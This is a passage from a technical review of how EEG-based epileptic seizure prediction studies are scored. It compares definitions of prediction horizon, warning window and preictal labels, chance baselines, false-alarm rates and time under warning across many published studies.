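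Published comparisons weakly support the same conclusion. Truong and colleagues identified three earlier studies that had in effect used a horizon of zero and reported sensitivities of 95.4% to 100%, and warned that these results could be over-estimates. Studies with a longer horizon, mostly on the same hospital's recordings, reported 42% to 96.6%. Among these, three that required 10 seconds' notice reported 73% to 87%, and three that required 10 minutes reported 60% to 91%. Results vary this widely even at a single horizon, so differences in method and patients must account for much of the spread.

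Lopes and colleagues make a similar comparison with an earlier system by Direito and colleagues, which used the same European database and required 10 seconds' notice. The Direito system predicted 39% of seizures with 0.21 false alarms an hour. The Lopes system with the closest false-alarm rate, 0.24 an hour, predicted 18%. The shorter horizon may explain part of the gap, but the patients and algorithms also differed.

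### One term, several meanings

Papers define "prediction horizon" differently. Schelter's team, which included the researchers who had coined the term, renamed the minimum notice "intervention time" and used "prediction horizon" for the notice and the warning window together. They warned that merging the two artificially raises sensitivity. In Chen's work on dogs, the prediction horizon is how long a warning lasts. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* likewise uses the term for warning windows of 60, 90 and 120 minutes.

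Other papers use "prediction horizon" for a stretch of EEG measured backwards from the seizure. In *Epileptic seizure prediction based on EEG using pseudo-three-dimensional CNN*, the horizon runs from 15 to 5 minutes before onset, and the "seizure occurrence period" is the time when the patient has symptoms. In *Seamless integration for enhanced seizure prediction using HybridConvMobileNet on Typhoon HIL*, Upadhyay, Kumar and colleagues (2025) place the horizon between 35 and 5 minutes before onset and call the last 5 minutes before the seizure the "seizure occurrence period".

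| Source | Name for the minimum notice | Name for the warning window |
|---|---|---|
| Winterhalder and colleagues, Maiwald and colleagues | Seizure prediction horizon | Seizure occurrence period |
| Schelter and colleagues | Intervention time | Seizure occurrence period |
| Chen and colleagues | Forecasting horizon | Prediction horizon |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Seizure occurrence period | Seizure prediction horizon |
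| *Epileptic seizure prediction based on EEG using pseudo-three-dimensional CNN* | No separate name | Seizure prediction horizon |

These differences can badly mislead a reader. Upadhyay's team and *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* both used the CHB-MIT recordings and labelled the EEG from 35 to 5 minutes before each seizure as preictal. The ensemble study reports a 5-minute horizon and a 30-minute occurrence period, while Upadhyay's team reports a 30-minute horizon and a 5-minute occurrence period. A reader who knows only the original definitions would wrongly conclude that Upadhyay's system gives at least half an hour's notice and then narrows the seizure down to five minutes.

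Chen's "prediction horizon" of 4 hours looks 24 times as long as Lopes's 10 minutes, but Chen requires only three times as much notice, 30 minutes against 10. Truong and colleagues found that one study had reported a horizon of 30 minutes when its horizon was actually zero, because it counted any alarm in the half hour before a seizure, including one at onset. Studies can be compared safely only by the earliest and latest moments before a seizure at which an alarm counts as correct.

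It can be hard to tell which prediction horizon a study used. Upadhyay's team defines a successful alert in one place as one that comes "up to 5 minutes" before the seizure, and in another as one that comes between 35 and 5 minutes before it. Almost no alarm would meet both definitions, yet the paper reports the same result for each, with 99.18% of seizures predicted and a false prediction rate of 0.0055.

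### An alarm two minutes before the seizure

With a 5-minute horizon, *Random Forest classifier for EEG-based seizure prediction* (2021) would count an alarm two minutes before onset as false. *Bridging the Gap Between Patient-specific and Patient-independent Seizure Prediction via Knowledge Distillation* also defines a horizon, but it counts a warning anywhere in the preictal interval or the horizon as successful, so the horizon excludes no alarms and the same alarm would count as a correct prediction.

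A researcher can also remove the last few minutes before each seizure from the test data. A late alarm in those minutes then no longer counts as a false alarm, though the system may still miss the seizure. Upadhyay's team extends this to real-time operation, where the final five minutes pass through "without active classification". A device in use could not follow that rule, because it would have to know when the seizure was coming.

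The choice can greatly affect a single patient's measured sensitivity. Lopes and colleagues had on average 2.2 test seizures per patient, so reclassifying one alarm could change a patient's sensitivity by about 45 percentage points.

### When the seizure may already have started

Any horizon depends on the time someone marked as the start of the seizure. Winterhalder and colleagues used the first unambiguous seizure pattern on the EEG, as judged by certified specialists. Another specialist might mark the start later, and a researcher who relied on visible symptoms might mark it later still.

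If the abnormal discharge begins at 10:00:00 but the expert marks onset at 10:00:20, a detector that responds at 10:00:12 appears to give eight seconds' notice. With a 5-second horizon, this counts as a successful prediction even though the seizure was already 12 seconds old, whereas with a 1-minute horizon it counts as a false alarm. The horizon therefore has to be longer than any plausible error in marking the onset. With a 5-minute horizon, a 20-second error affects only the few alarms that fall within 20 seconds of the limits for a correct prediction.

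In *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using Patient-Adaptive Transformer Networks*, Mahdi and Baghdadi (2026) trained a separate model for each of three patients to predict whether a seizure would start within the next 30 seconds. They call this a 30-second prediction horizon, but it is a warning window with no minimum notice. The models caught every seizure, with an average "prediction delay" of 7, 13 and 30 seconds in the three patients. Mahdi and Baghdadi note that prediction approaches detection when the horizon is very short.

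Their data summary suggests that two of the models may have been trained partly on the seizures themselves. The models read 30-second segments that start every 15 seconds, and a segment is labelled pre-seizure if a seizure begins within 30 seconds of its end, so each seizure can have at most three pre-seizure segments. One patient had three seizures, which allows nine such segments, but the percentages in the summary work out to 39. Another had four seizures, which allows 12, but the percentages work out to 37. The most likely explanation is that segments recorded during the seizures were also labelled pre-seizure. The third patient had seven seizures, which allows 21 segments, and the percentages work out to 22. That patient's model raised 13.8 false alarms an hour, while the other two raised none.

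### One long warning or several wrong ones

Alarms often repeat, and the rule for combining them can turn a failure into a success. Suppose a system's output rises above the alarm threshold 42 minutes before a seizure and stays there. Lopes and colleagues required 10 minutes' notice, used a 30-minute window and blocked new alarms for 40 minutes after each one. Under their rules, the first alarm is false because its window closes two minutes before the seizure. The system can then raise another alarm, but this gives only two minutes' notice, so it is also false and the seizure counts as missed. If the system instead extends an active warning for as long as the output stays high, the same output produces one correct warning and no false ones.

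Chen and colleagues used such extensions. Their system made a prediction every two hours, each positive prediction started a four-hour warning, and consecutive warnings merged. In the four dogs, the first warning came on average 6.7, 11.5, 13.8 and 14 hours before the seizure. Chen and colleagues present these long lead times as an advantage because they leave time for treatment.

A four-hour warning that starts 14 hours before a seizure ends 10 hours before it. Covering the whole period up to the seizure takes at least four warnings, for instance at 14, 10, 6 and 2 hours before it. If these are scored separately, three are false alarms and one is correct, but if they are merged into one warning, there are no false alarms. Merging therefore lowers the false prediction rate without changing sensitivity. It also obscures how much notice the owner had, because nothing at the 14-hour mark would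 have shown that this warning, unlike other warnings, would end in a seizure.

*CG-MambaNet* uses an even looser rule. An alarm starts when the predicted risk stays above a threshold for 30 seconds and ends after 60 seconds below it. The alarm is correct if any part of it overlaps the 30 minutes before a seizure, and there is no prediction horizon. An alarm therefore counts as correct if it lasts from 50 to 29 minutes before a seizure, or if it begins one second before onset. Both alarms would be false under Maiwald's rule with a 5-minute horizon and a 30-minute window.

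The study reports a mean lead time of 23.4 minutes on the CHB-MIT recordings, measured from the start of each correct alarm, and treats anything over 20 minutes as useful for automatic stimulation. Three alarms with lead times of 45 minutes, 24 minutes and 72 seconds could produce that mean, yet a patient who needed five minutes to act would have had enough time after only two of them.

The study's event-level sensitivity can also rise when a system gives several separate alarms before the same seizure, because the formula divides correct alarms by correct alarms plus missed seizures. If a system gives three alarms before each of two seizures and misses two others, the formula gives 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%, although the system predicted only half of the seizures.

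Merging is justified because no sensible device would sound an alarm for every false prediction. When every ten-second piece of EEG counts separately, the same model makes 112.4 false predictions an hour, nearly two a minute. Merging and smoothing them into events leaves 0.32 an hour, but that rate doesn't measure how long the alarms lasted. The model misclassified about 23.5% of interictal pieces. If a similar share of the time stayed above the threshold after smoothing, each false alarm would have lasted about 44 minutes on average. The study's main results don't include time in warning, which would show whether this estimate is right.

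### When a few seconds are enough

Some devices need only a very short horizon. An implant that stimulates the brain does not have to wake a patient or wait for a drug to be absorbed, so requiring five minutes' notice from it would reject useful alarms. Winterhalder and Maiwald both allowed for this. A 5-second horizon is a fair test of a system built to deliver such stimulation.

A study with a 5-second horizon supports only the narrower claim that a device could start stimulating shortly before the marked onset, not that patients would receive a usable warning. Researchers would need to state how they marked the onset and report how much notice each alarm gave, because a mean can conceal alarms that came after the seizure had begun. They would also have to subtract the system's own delay. *CG-MambaNet* averages its risk score over 60 seconds and then waits for 30 seconds above the threshold,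 so a signal that appears only 20 seconds before onset cannot trigger an alarm in time. Upadhyay's team reports a processing delay of 0.1 to 1 second, which is fast enough, but also describes alarms "within 5 seconds of seizure onset", a result for a seizure detector, as evidence of clinical suitability.

Such a system should be compared with a good detector running on the same recordings, since implants on the market already stimulate when they detect the electrical start of a seizure. If the predictor acts five seconds before the marked onset and the detector two seconds after it, the predictor acts seven seconds earlier. Whether that justifies its false alarms depends on whether the earlier stimulation stops more seizures, which only a trial of the stimulation can show.

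## Warning window: how long a warning stays valid

The prediction horizon is the minimum time allowed between an alarm and a seizure, and the warning window is the additional time within which the seizure may start. Winterhalder and colleagues introduced the window because no existing system could predict the minute a seizure would start. Its length, w, is the amount of imprecision the researchers accept.

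In the scoring rule h < a ≤ h + w, a longer window raises only the upper limit. If a researcher keeps the same alarms and raises w from 30 to 60 minutes, every seizure that counted as predicted still counts. Some missed seizures may now count as predicted too, and the alarms before them stop counting as false. Sensitivity therefore can't fall and the number of false alarms can't rise, even if the system has learned nothing about the seizures.

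Lopes and colleagues found no consensus on the best window length, though most published studies that searched for one arrived at a length between 30 and 60 minutes. The 2022 review *The performance evaluation of the state-of-the-art EEG-based seizure prediction models* lists studies with windows from 10 minutes to two hours.

### Alarms that ignore the brain

A device with no electrodes could raise alarms at random, on average λ times an hour. It would predict a seizure if at least one alarm fell in the period of length w that ends h before the onset. The horizon h moves this period earlier without changing its length, so h does not affect the chance that an alarm falls in it.

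To find the device's sensitivity, Winterhalder and colleagues divided the stretch into w / I tiny intervals of length I. Each contains an alarm with probability λI, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − λI)^(w/I). As I shrinks, this approaches e^(−λw), which gives

S(random) = 1 − e^(−λw).

Papers often write this as 1 − exp(−FPR × SOP), where FPR is the false prediction rate (λ) and SOP is the seizure occurrence period (w).

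A device that sounds an alarm by the clock, once every 1/λ hours, does better:

S(periodic) = min(λw, 1).

Random alarms sometimes bunch together, and a second alarm before the same seizure adds nothing. Evenly spaced alarms avoid this waste. No blind device with the same alarm rate λ can do better, because a stretch of length w contains λw alarms on average however they are timed, and the share of stretches with at least one alarm cannot exceed that average.

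Winterhalder and colleagues calculated that, with one false alarm an hour and a 50-minute window, random alarms would have a sensitivity of 57% and periodic alarms 83%. The next table uses 0.15 false alarms an hour, the highest rate they considered reasonable, and adds random alarms at one an hour for comparison.

| Warning window | Random alarms, 0.15 an hour | Periodic alarms, 0.15 an hour | Random alarms, 1 an hour |
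|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| 30 minutes | 7.2% | 7.5% | 39.3% |
| 60 minutes | 13.9% | 15.0% | 63.2% |
| 120 minutes | 25.9% | 30.0% | 86.5% |
| 240 minutes | 45.1% | 60.0% | 98.2% |

The periodic column, λw, also gives the share of time the patient spends under warning if warnings don't overlap. With a four-hour window, a false-alarm rate of 0.15 an hour would keep a patient under warning for 60% of the day.

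Researchers still use the random formula as a benchmark. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* reports 1.25 false alarms an hour with a 30-minute window. Random alarms at each patient's own rate would average 44.6% sensitivity, compared with 72.8% for the system. Random alarms would be expected to predict 60 of the 141 seizures, and the system predicted 97.

The formula underestimates chance performance here, though. The system stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm, so no 30-minute window can contain two of its alarms. A blind device that followed the same rule would have a sensitivity of λw, the same as the clock's, or about 63% on average. With each patient's published rate, it would predict roughly 84 of the 141 seizures. The system still does better, but by about 13 seizures instead of the 37 the formula gives.

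### Scoring a system at many settings

Winterhalder and colleagues concluded that no single number could describe a prediction system. They proposed the seizure prediction characteristic, which treats sensitivity as a function of the maximum false prediction rate, the horizon and the warning window. A researcher fixes these three values, makes the system as sensitive as possible within that false prediction rate, and records the share of seizures it predicts. Repeating this for other values gives a set of curves, which the researcher can plot against those of the random and periodic devices.

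The length of a recording limits how low a false-alarm rate researchers can confirm. Confirming a rate of one false alarm a day takes at least 24 hours of seizure-free recording. Confirming a rate of three a month, which is how often patients usually have seizures, would take at least ten days.

The team tested the idea on the dynamical similarity index, a published method that compares the current EEG with a five-minute reference recorded far from any seizure and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. The data were 582 hours of EEG, including 88 seizures, recorded with electrodes inside the skulls of 21 patients. Each patient contributed 24 hours of interictal data and the 50 minutes before each of two to five seizures.

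With a 30-minute window and between one and 3.6 false alarms a day, the index predicted 21% to 42% of seizures. Random alarms at those rates would predict 2% to 7%, so the index clearly performed better than chance. But even one false alarm a day is ten times the seizure frequency of a typical patient at home.

The team then held the rate at 0.15 an hour and varied the window. Sensitivity was 10% to 20% with windows of a few minutes. It rose faster than the blind devices' sensitivity until the window reached 36 minutes, then levelled off at about 50%, and after that rose only as fast as theirs. Extending the window from 36 to 50 minutes raises the sensitivity of random alarms from 8.6% to 11.8%, so reporting the 50-minute result would add about three percentage points unrelated to the EEG. Because the team had only 50 minutes of recording before each seizure, they could not test whether the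 index also responded to changes hours earlier.

### Fewer false alarms, more hours of warning

Most systems block new alarms while a warning is active, since a patient who already expects a seizure does not need a second alarm. *EEG-based Epileptic Prediction via a Two-stage Channel-aware Set Transformer Network* blocks them for 30 minutes, the length of its warning window. The 2022 review reports that setting the blocked period equal to the window improved the final models' performance.

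Blocking makes the false prediction rate depend on the length of the warning window. In an invented example, a system's output crosses the alarm threshold 12 times on a day with no seizures, at 01:00, 01:40, 02:30, 07:00, 07:50, 09:10, 10:00, 13:00, 14:20, 15:30, 18:00 and 19:20. The prediction horizon is zero, and the system ignores any crossing during an active warning.

| Warning window | False alarms | Per hour of recording | Per hour in which an alarm was possible | Time in warning |
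|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 2 hours | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 67% |

With a four-hour window, the false prediction rate is a third of what it was with a 30-minute one, so the system looks three times as good, but the patient spends 16 hours a day under warning instead of six. A seizure at a random moment of such a day would fall within a warning 67% of the time, so a blind predictor matched on time in warning is harder to beat than one matched on false alarms.

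Blocking also makes it easier to tune a system. Winterhalder and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the similarity index approached 100% as they allowed up to one false alarm an hour. At that rate, a system that goes silent for half an hour after each alarm can raise a false alarm during only about half the recording. The researcher can then lower the threshold, predict more seizures and still report one false alarm an hour.

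One correction is to remove the blocked time from the denominator, as the fourth column of the table does. Batista, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction*, used this formula:

false prediction rate = false alarms / (interictal time − false alarms × blocked time).

Their standard system had 2.09 false alarms an hour by this measure. They blocked both the warning window, which averaged 28 minutes, and the 5-minute horizon. A system with those values would have about 0.97 false alarms per hour of recording, so the choice of denominator alone could halve the published figure. It would also be blocked for slightly more than half the time. Rates varied widely among the 37 patients, so this average would fit few of them.

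Other studies use other denominators. *CG-MambaNet* divides by "pure interictal" hours, which exclude its buffer around each seizure. *SeFEF* (2025), a software framework for evaluating seizure forecasts, defines the false positive rate as the share of forecasts that wrongly put the user on alert, so a rate of 0.2 means the user is wrongly on alert a fifth of the time. In most prediction papers, 0.2 means one false alarm every five hours, which could put the user on alert 10% of the time with 30-minute windows or 80% with four-hour ones.

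Schelter and colleagues measured the burden on patients directly by calculating the "false warning time", the share of time a patient spends waiting for a seizure that never comes, for four patients with 105 recorded seizures. Their system tracked how closely signals from different electrodes were synchronized, and they allowed at most two false alarms a day.

For one patient, a 120-minute window gave a sensitivity of almost 80%, but half of the alarms were false and the patient would have spent 15% of the time under false warnings. Halving the window lowered sensitivity by 30% and halved the false warning time. The share of false alarms rose slightly, so a reader who looked only at that share and sensitivity would see no benefit in the shorter window. Schelter and colleagues also cite an estimate of 63% false warning time for an earlier system by another group.

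### Time when the recorder was off

Gaps in long-term recordings can make the reported time in warning too low. A system cannot raise a warning without a signal, so if researchers include the gaps in the test, they count them as hours in which the system correctly gave no warning.

In Chen and colleagues' study, dog L7's test lasted 364 days, but only 123 of them contain data. Warnings covered 25% of the recorded time, or about 31 days. Dividing by all 364 days instead would reduce time in warning to 8% and the false prediction rate from 0.54 to 0.18 a day. In dog P2, with 42 recorded days out of 183, time in warning would fall from 27% to 6%. Sensitivity would not change, because seizures during gaps are not counted.

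Chen and colleagues criticised an earlier study of the same dogs for including the gaps in the recordings. Researchers also need a rule for warnings near the edges of a gap, because nobody can tell whether a seizure followed them. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* ignores alarms within ten minutes of a missing hour. A team that discards such warnings should also discard the time they covered, or those minutes will be counted as time without a warning.

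### What happened when researchers varied the window

The same scalp EEG study tested windows of 60, 90 and 120 minutes on 24 sets of CHB-MIT recordings with 170 seizures. It defined "specificity" as the share of ordinary time not spent under a false warning, so 100% minus specificity is the share spent under one. The last column below applies the periodic formula to the system's false-alarm rate.

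| Warning window | Sensitivity | False alarms per hour | Ordinary time under a false warning | Periodic alarms at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 81% | 0.47 | 39% | 47% |
| 90 minutes | 87% | 0.40 | 49% | 60% |
| 120 minutes | 89% | 0.39 | 63% | 78% |

With each longer window, the system improves on the two usual measures, predicting more seizures and raising fewer false alarms. The abstract gives the 120-minute result. But the false warning time rises from 39% to 63%, and the system's advantage over a clock shrinks from 34 percentage points to 11.

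The study did include periodic and random predictors. Their sensitivity also rose with the window, from 31% to 37% for the periodic predictor and from 18% to 23% for the random one. But the study set their alarms at each patient's average interval between seizures. The periodic predictor raised only about 0.15 false alarms an hour, so it was a much weaker comparison than one that raised alarms at the same rate as the system.

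Perfect sensitivity can mean very little, as the results for Patient 4 show. The system predicted all four seizures with every warning window, and its false-alarm rate fell from 0.85 to 0.48 an hour as the window grew. Yet the patient would have spent 82% of ordinary time under a false warning with the shortest window and 87% with the longest.

In *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* (Gadhoumi, Gotman and Lina, 2015), the two kinds of measure give opposite results. The researchers recorded 17 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy through electrodes deep in the brain. Whenever their system detected a preictal change, it switched on a warning for a minimum time, which covered both the prediction horizon and the warning window. Further detections extended the warning. The researchers varied the minimum between 5 and 60 minutes.

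| | Minimum of 50 to 60 minutes | Minimum below 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with above-chance results | 10 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Time in warning | 35% to 37% | 30% |
| False alarms per hour | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

These figures are for the version that used a single measure of the EEG's irregularity, and the averages seem to cover only the patients with above-chance results. The short settings produced at least five times as many false alarms as the long ones, but slightly less time in warning. Dividing time in warning by the number of warnings per hour gives an average warning of about 67 minutes with the long settings and 28 minutes with the short ones, so the short settings mostly split the same warned time into more warnings.

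The fall from ten patients to six is evidence for long windows. Gadhoumi and colleagues compared each patient's sensitivity with the share of time spent in warning, so longer warnings had to catch more seizures than their extra time would by chance. The first preictal changes also came on average 37 to 76 minutes before the seizure, depending on the setting, which is too early for a short warning to still be valid when the seizure began. However, Gadhoumi and colleagues compared the settings on the test data, so the best setting may have performed well partly because it was chosen after the results were known.

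The 2022 review lists three further methods that researchers tested with both 30-minute and 50-minute windows, all on recordings from Freiburg. With the longer window, sensitivity rose from 85.1% to 93.6% in the first, from 86.7% to 92.9% in the second and from 90.4% to 91.7% in the third. The false prediction rate stayed the same in the first and fell in the other two. Chance explains very little of the largest gain, because at that method's rate of 0.08 false alarms an hour, an accidental alarm would fall in the extra 20 minutes before fewer than 3% of the seizures the method had missed with the 30-minute window. Some alarms probably responded to changes that began more than half an hour before the seizure. The gain was still small, since the percentages fit 40 and 44 out of 47 seizures, a difference of four.

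Batista and colleagues chose a separate window for each patient. They tried lengths from 10 to 55 minutes, in steps of five, on each patient's first three seizures, then tested the best length on the later seizures. The chosen windows averaged about 28 minutes, but the median was 20. Many patients had windows of 10 to 20 minutes and another group had 50 to 55, so the average describes few patients well.

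Even after this search, some seizures counted as missed because an alarm came moments before the window opened. The system's output was correctly above the threshold close to the seizure, but the early alarm had blocked any others. Batista and colleagues blocked further alarms for the length of the horizon plus the window. An alarm up to five minutes too early therefore made a miss certain, because the system could not raise another until less than the required five minutes remained before the seizure. They suspected that a longer window would have turned some of these misses into successes, with no change in what the system detected.

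### The case for long windows and for short ones

A long window is reasonable if the risk itself lasts for hours. Schelter and colleagues cite reports of EEG changes from minutes to several hours before a seizure. Suppose a patient is at high risk from noon until four, the system raises an alarm at noon, and a seizure comes at half past three. With a 30-minute window, this counts as a false alarm and a missed seizure, but with a four-hour window the system gets credit for identifying the high-risk period. A warning covering the whole afternoon may be enough for someone deciding whether to drive or swim that day.

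The harm from a long window depends on how the patient or device uses the warning. Winterhalder and colleagues note that a person who expects a seizure at any moment feels more stress the longer the wait lasts. A drug or electrical stimulation would have to work for the whole window, which increases the risk of side effects. They concluded that clinical considerations should set a maximum window for each type of device. Researchers seldom know which device will use a prediction method while they are developing it, so the team calculated sensitivity for a range of windows. Batista and colleagues stopped at 55 minutes because patients often prefer periods shorter than an hour. According to the 2022 review, most studies use 30 minutes because of patients' anxiety.

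How much false warning is acceptable also depends on how often the patient has seizures. Schelter and colleagues thought that four hours a day might be acceptable to someone who had frequent seizures and a system that predicted most of them. For a person with three seizures a month, it would mean about 120 hours of false warning a month, or 40 hours for every seizure, even if the system predicted every one.

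## Preictal window and excluded data: what the model is trained and tested on

Researchers use the warning window to judge a system's alarms, but first they have to train the model on EEG from shortly before seizures and from ordinary hours. They label a fixed period before each seizure as preictal and a set of hours far from any seizure as interictal, and usually exclude everything in between. They often use the same labels to choose which hours to test on.

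### One stretch of recording with two uses

The preictal window determines which data are labelled preictal for training, and the warning window determines which alarms are scored as correct, but many teams give them the same length. With a 5-minute horizon and a 30-minute warning window, an alarm is correct if it comes between 35 and 5 minutes before a seizure, so it is natural to label exactly those 30 minutes as preictal. A model that learned the labels perfectly would then raise alarms only when they counted as correct.

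The preictal window used for training can differ from the window in which an alarm counts as correct. Wu and colleagues labelled the hour before each seizure as preictal, but accepted an alarm only if it came between 50 and 30 minutes before onset. Two-thirds of the preictal EEG their network learned from therefore came from times when an alarm would count as false. The average lead time was between 45 and 50 minutes in all 13 patients, about as early as the rule allowed. The two hours before the labelled hour counted as neither preictal nor interictal, so a network that had been signalling a seizure since the start of those two hours would probably have received the same score.

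### Nobody can mark where the preictal state begins

Without an agreed definition of the preictal state, researchers have to choose how much EEG to label as preictal. Leal, Curty and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised EEG preictal interval identification in patients with drug-resistant epilepsy*, found that most prediction studies use a fixed window of 2 to 90 minutes. Studies that tried several lengths, from 2 to 240 minutes, got their best results on average with 28 to 60 minutes. For some patients the best length was the longest one tested, so a longer one might have done better.

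Estimates for individual seizures vary far more. Koutsouvelis, Chybowski and colleagues (2024), in *Preictal Period Optimization for Deep Learning-Based Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, cite two studies that used the EEG to estimate when the preictal period began. The estimates ranged from 5 to 173 minutes before seizure onset, with averages of 25 to 48 minutes.

Leal's team tried to find the preictal state without first choosing its length. They analysed scalp EEG from the 4.5 hours before each of 226 lead seizures in 41 patients, recorded in hospital while doctors reduced the patients' medicines. They calculated hundreds of features for every five seconds of EEG, then compressed them to three numbers that could be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. Clustering programs grouped the points without information about which came just before the seizure. Five researchers then judged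 whether a distinct group of points lay within the last two hours before the seizure.

They found such a group before 116 seizures (51%), in 37 of the 41 patients. On average, it began 47.6 minutes (SD 27.3) before onset and lasted 22.9 minutes (SD 21.0). Fewer than half of the groups lasted until the seizure.

A typical preictal label fits those averages badly. A change that starts 48 minutes before a seizure and lasts 23 minutes ends 25 minutes before onset. If a researcher labels the last 30 minutes as preictal, only the first five contain the change, and the model trains on 25 minutes of "preictal" EEG that may look ordinary.

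Even these groups may not all be related to seizures. For 47 seizures, the team ran part of the analysis on the same hours of the previous day, when no seizure followed. A distinct group appeared in 21% of these control periods, compared with 45% of the periods before seizures. A fair share of the groups the method finds therefore have another cause, in some cases a change between sleep and waking.

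### Training on 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes

Koutsouvelis's team tested the effect of the preictal label by changing only its length. They trained a separate network for each of 19 cases from the CHB-MIT scalp recordings, labelling the last 60, 45, 30 or 15 minutes before each seizure as preictal. Each network classified five-second pieces of EEG. For each test, the team held back one seizure's preictal pieces and added an equal number of interictal pieces.

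At each patient's best label length, the network identified 99.31% of preictal pieces and 95.34% of interictal ones. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen preictal piece higher than a randomly chosen interictal one, was 99.35%. Guessing would give 50%. The team picked the best length from the test results. They also trained on seizures from both before and after the test seizure, which they acknowledge could inflate the scores.

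Changing the label hardly moved these measures. The F1 score, which combines the share of preictal pieces found with the share of "preictal" answers that were right, never varied by more than 3.2% within a patient. The team then ran the networks on up to ten hours of continuous EEG before a seizure, and the differences were much larger. They summarised this behaviour in a measure called the Continuous Input-Output Performance Ratio (CIOPR), which works as follows:

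1. Average the network's output over successive 8-minute periods and fit an S-shaped curve to it, rising from "interictal" to "preictal".
2. Measure E, how many minutes before the seizure the output settles near its maximum, and Q, how long it stays quiet before the curve begins to rise.
3. Calculate the average error in each stretch, e₁ and e₂. A perfect output would be 1 throughout E and 0 throughout Q.
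4. Combine them as E(1 − e₁) + η[Q(1 − e₂) + c]. The term c compensates for the quiet time lost when a network predicts earlier, and η stops the long quiet stretch from dominating the total.
5. Divide by the highest total among the four label lengths, so that the best length scores 1.

Thirteen patients had enough continuous recording for this test.

| Preictal label | F1 score | Output settles before onset | CIOPR |
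|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.952 | 73 minutes | 0.99 |
| 45 minutes | 0.948 | 65 minutes | 0.91 |
| 30 minutes | 0.951 | 53 minutes | 0.79 |
| 15 minutes | 0.942 | 45 minutes | 0.71 |

CIOPR shows that networks with nearly identical F1 scores can behave very differently over a day. But it is a poor way to choose the preictal length, because its formula rewards early prediction without limit. Koutsouvelis and colleagues concede that this is the main reason the 60-minute label came out best. In one patient the output settled up to 218 minutes before a seizure, which raises CIOPR but would be a false alarm under any of the common warning windows. They note that with a 30-minute horizon, this patient would need a warning window of at least three hours.

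The preictal label covered at most the last hour before a seizure, but on average the networks were already halfway to signalling a seizure more than two hours ahead. The fitted curve reached its midpoint 143 minutes before the seizure with the 60-minute label and 125 minutes before it with the 15-minute label. The 95.34% score for interictal pieces doesn't reflect these early signals, because the team took no interictal data from the four hours before a seizure.

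### Thirty, sixty and ninety minutes, with one day or two

*Seizure Prediction Using Channel-Optimized Intracranial EEG With Variable Interictal and Preictal Durations*, published by Wang, Li and colleagues in June 2026, tested different amounts of preictal and interictal data in ten patients with 49 seizures from a public set of intracranial recordings. The preictal label was 30, 60 or 90 minutes long and ended five minutes before onset, and each patient contributed either 24 or 48 hours of interictal data. An alarm sounded when at least 16 of 20 consecutive four-second segments looked preictal. The results are for the best of three ways of combining the electrodes in each patient, which inflates all of them.

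| Interictal data | Preictal label | Interictal pieces correct | AUC | F1 score | Seizures predicted | False alarms per hour | Time under false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 30 minutes | 93.3% | 0.896 | 0.789 | 47 of 49 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 24 hours | 60 minutes | 94.4% | 0.909 | 0.838 | 48 of 49 | 0.07 | 8% |
| 24 hours | 90 minutes | 94.6% | 0.912 | 0.858 | 47 of 49 | 0.05 | 8% |
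| 48 hours | 30 minutes | 90.0% | 0.860 | 0.626 | 46 of 49 | 0.21 | 12% |
| 48 hours | 60 minutes | 91.2% | 0.854 | 0.678 | 46 of 49 | 0.12 | 13% |
| 48 hours | 90 minutes | 88.9% | 0.867 | 0.725 | 47 of 49 | 0.12 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the false-alarm rate, assuming that each warning lasts for the horizon plus the window. With 24 hours of interictal data, patients would have spent slightly more time under false warnings with the 90-minute label, even though it seems to cut the number of false alarms by more than half. Wang and colleagues made the warning window as long as the label and required alarms to be at least the horizon plus the window apart, so the minimum gap between alarms grew from 35 to 95 minutes.

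Longer preictal labels can also raise the F1 score without any improvement in the model. For example, if a patient has five seizures and a model always classifies 87% of preictal pieces and 94% of interictal pieces correctly, its F1 score is 0.71 with 30-minute labels and 24 hours of interictal data. Lengthening the labels to 90 minutes raises the score to 0.84, because there are three times as many preictal pieces but the same number of false positives. Keeping the 30-minute labels and doubling the interictal data lowers it to 0.58.

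AUC doesn't depend on these proportions, and it was lower with 48 hours than with 24 at every label length. Wang's team suggests that two days of EEG include brain states that don't appear in a single day. The number of training pieces stayed the same, so the network had to learn more kinds of ordinary EEG from the same number of examples. Using one day per patient instead of two would have cut the published false-alarm rate by about 40% to 60%.

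### How hours drop out of the score

The excluded zone comes from a sequence of steps that each seem harmless. Suppose a researcher chooses a 5-minute horizon and a 30-minute preictal label:

1. Label the EEG from 35 to 5 minutes before each seizure as preictal.
2. Label everything more than four hours from any seizure as interictal.
3. Train the model on these two classes and set aside the rest, about seven and a half hours around each isolated seizure.
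4. Test the model on the same two classes.
5. Divide the number of alarms in the interictal hours by the number of interictal hours, and report this as the false prediction rate.

When the hours around a seizure are excluded from testing, an alarm two hours before a seizure or an hour after one counts as neither correct nor false. These hours are probably the hardest to classify. Koutsouvelis's continuous recordings show that networks can start signalling long before the labelled preictal period, and Wu's network also signalled through most of the first hour after a seizure.

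In an invented example, a day has one seizure at 12:00 and eleven alarms, at 03:10, 08:30, 09:40, 10:30, 11:40, 12:40, 13:30, 14:20, 15:15, 16:30 and 21:10. Only the 11:40 alarm is correct, so sensitivity is 100% whichever excluded zone is used.

| Excluded around the seizure | Unscored period | False alarms counted | Hours counted | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 10 | 24 | 0.42 |
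| 1 hour before and after | 11:00 to 13:00 | 9 | 22 | 0.41 |
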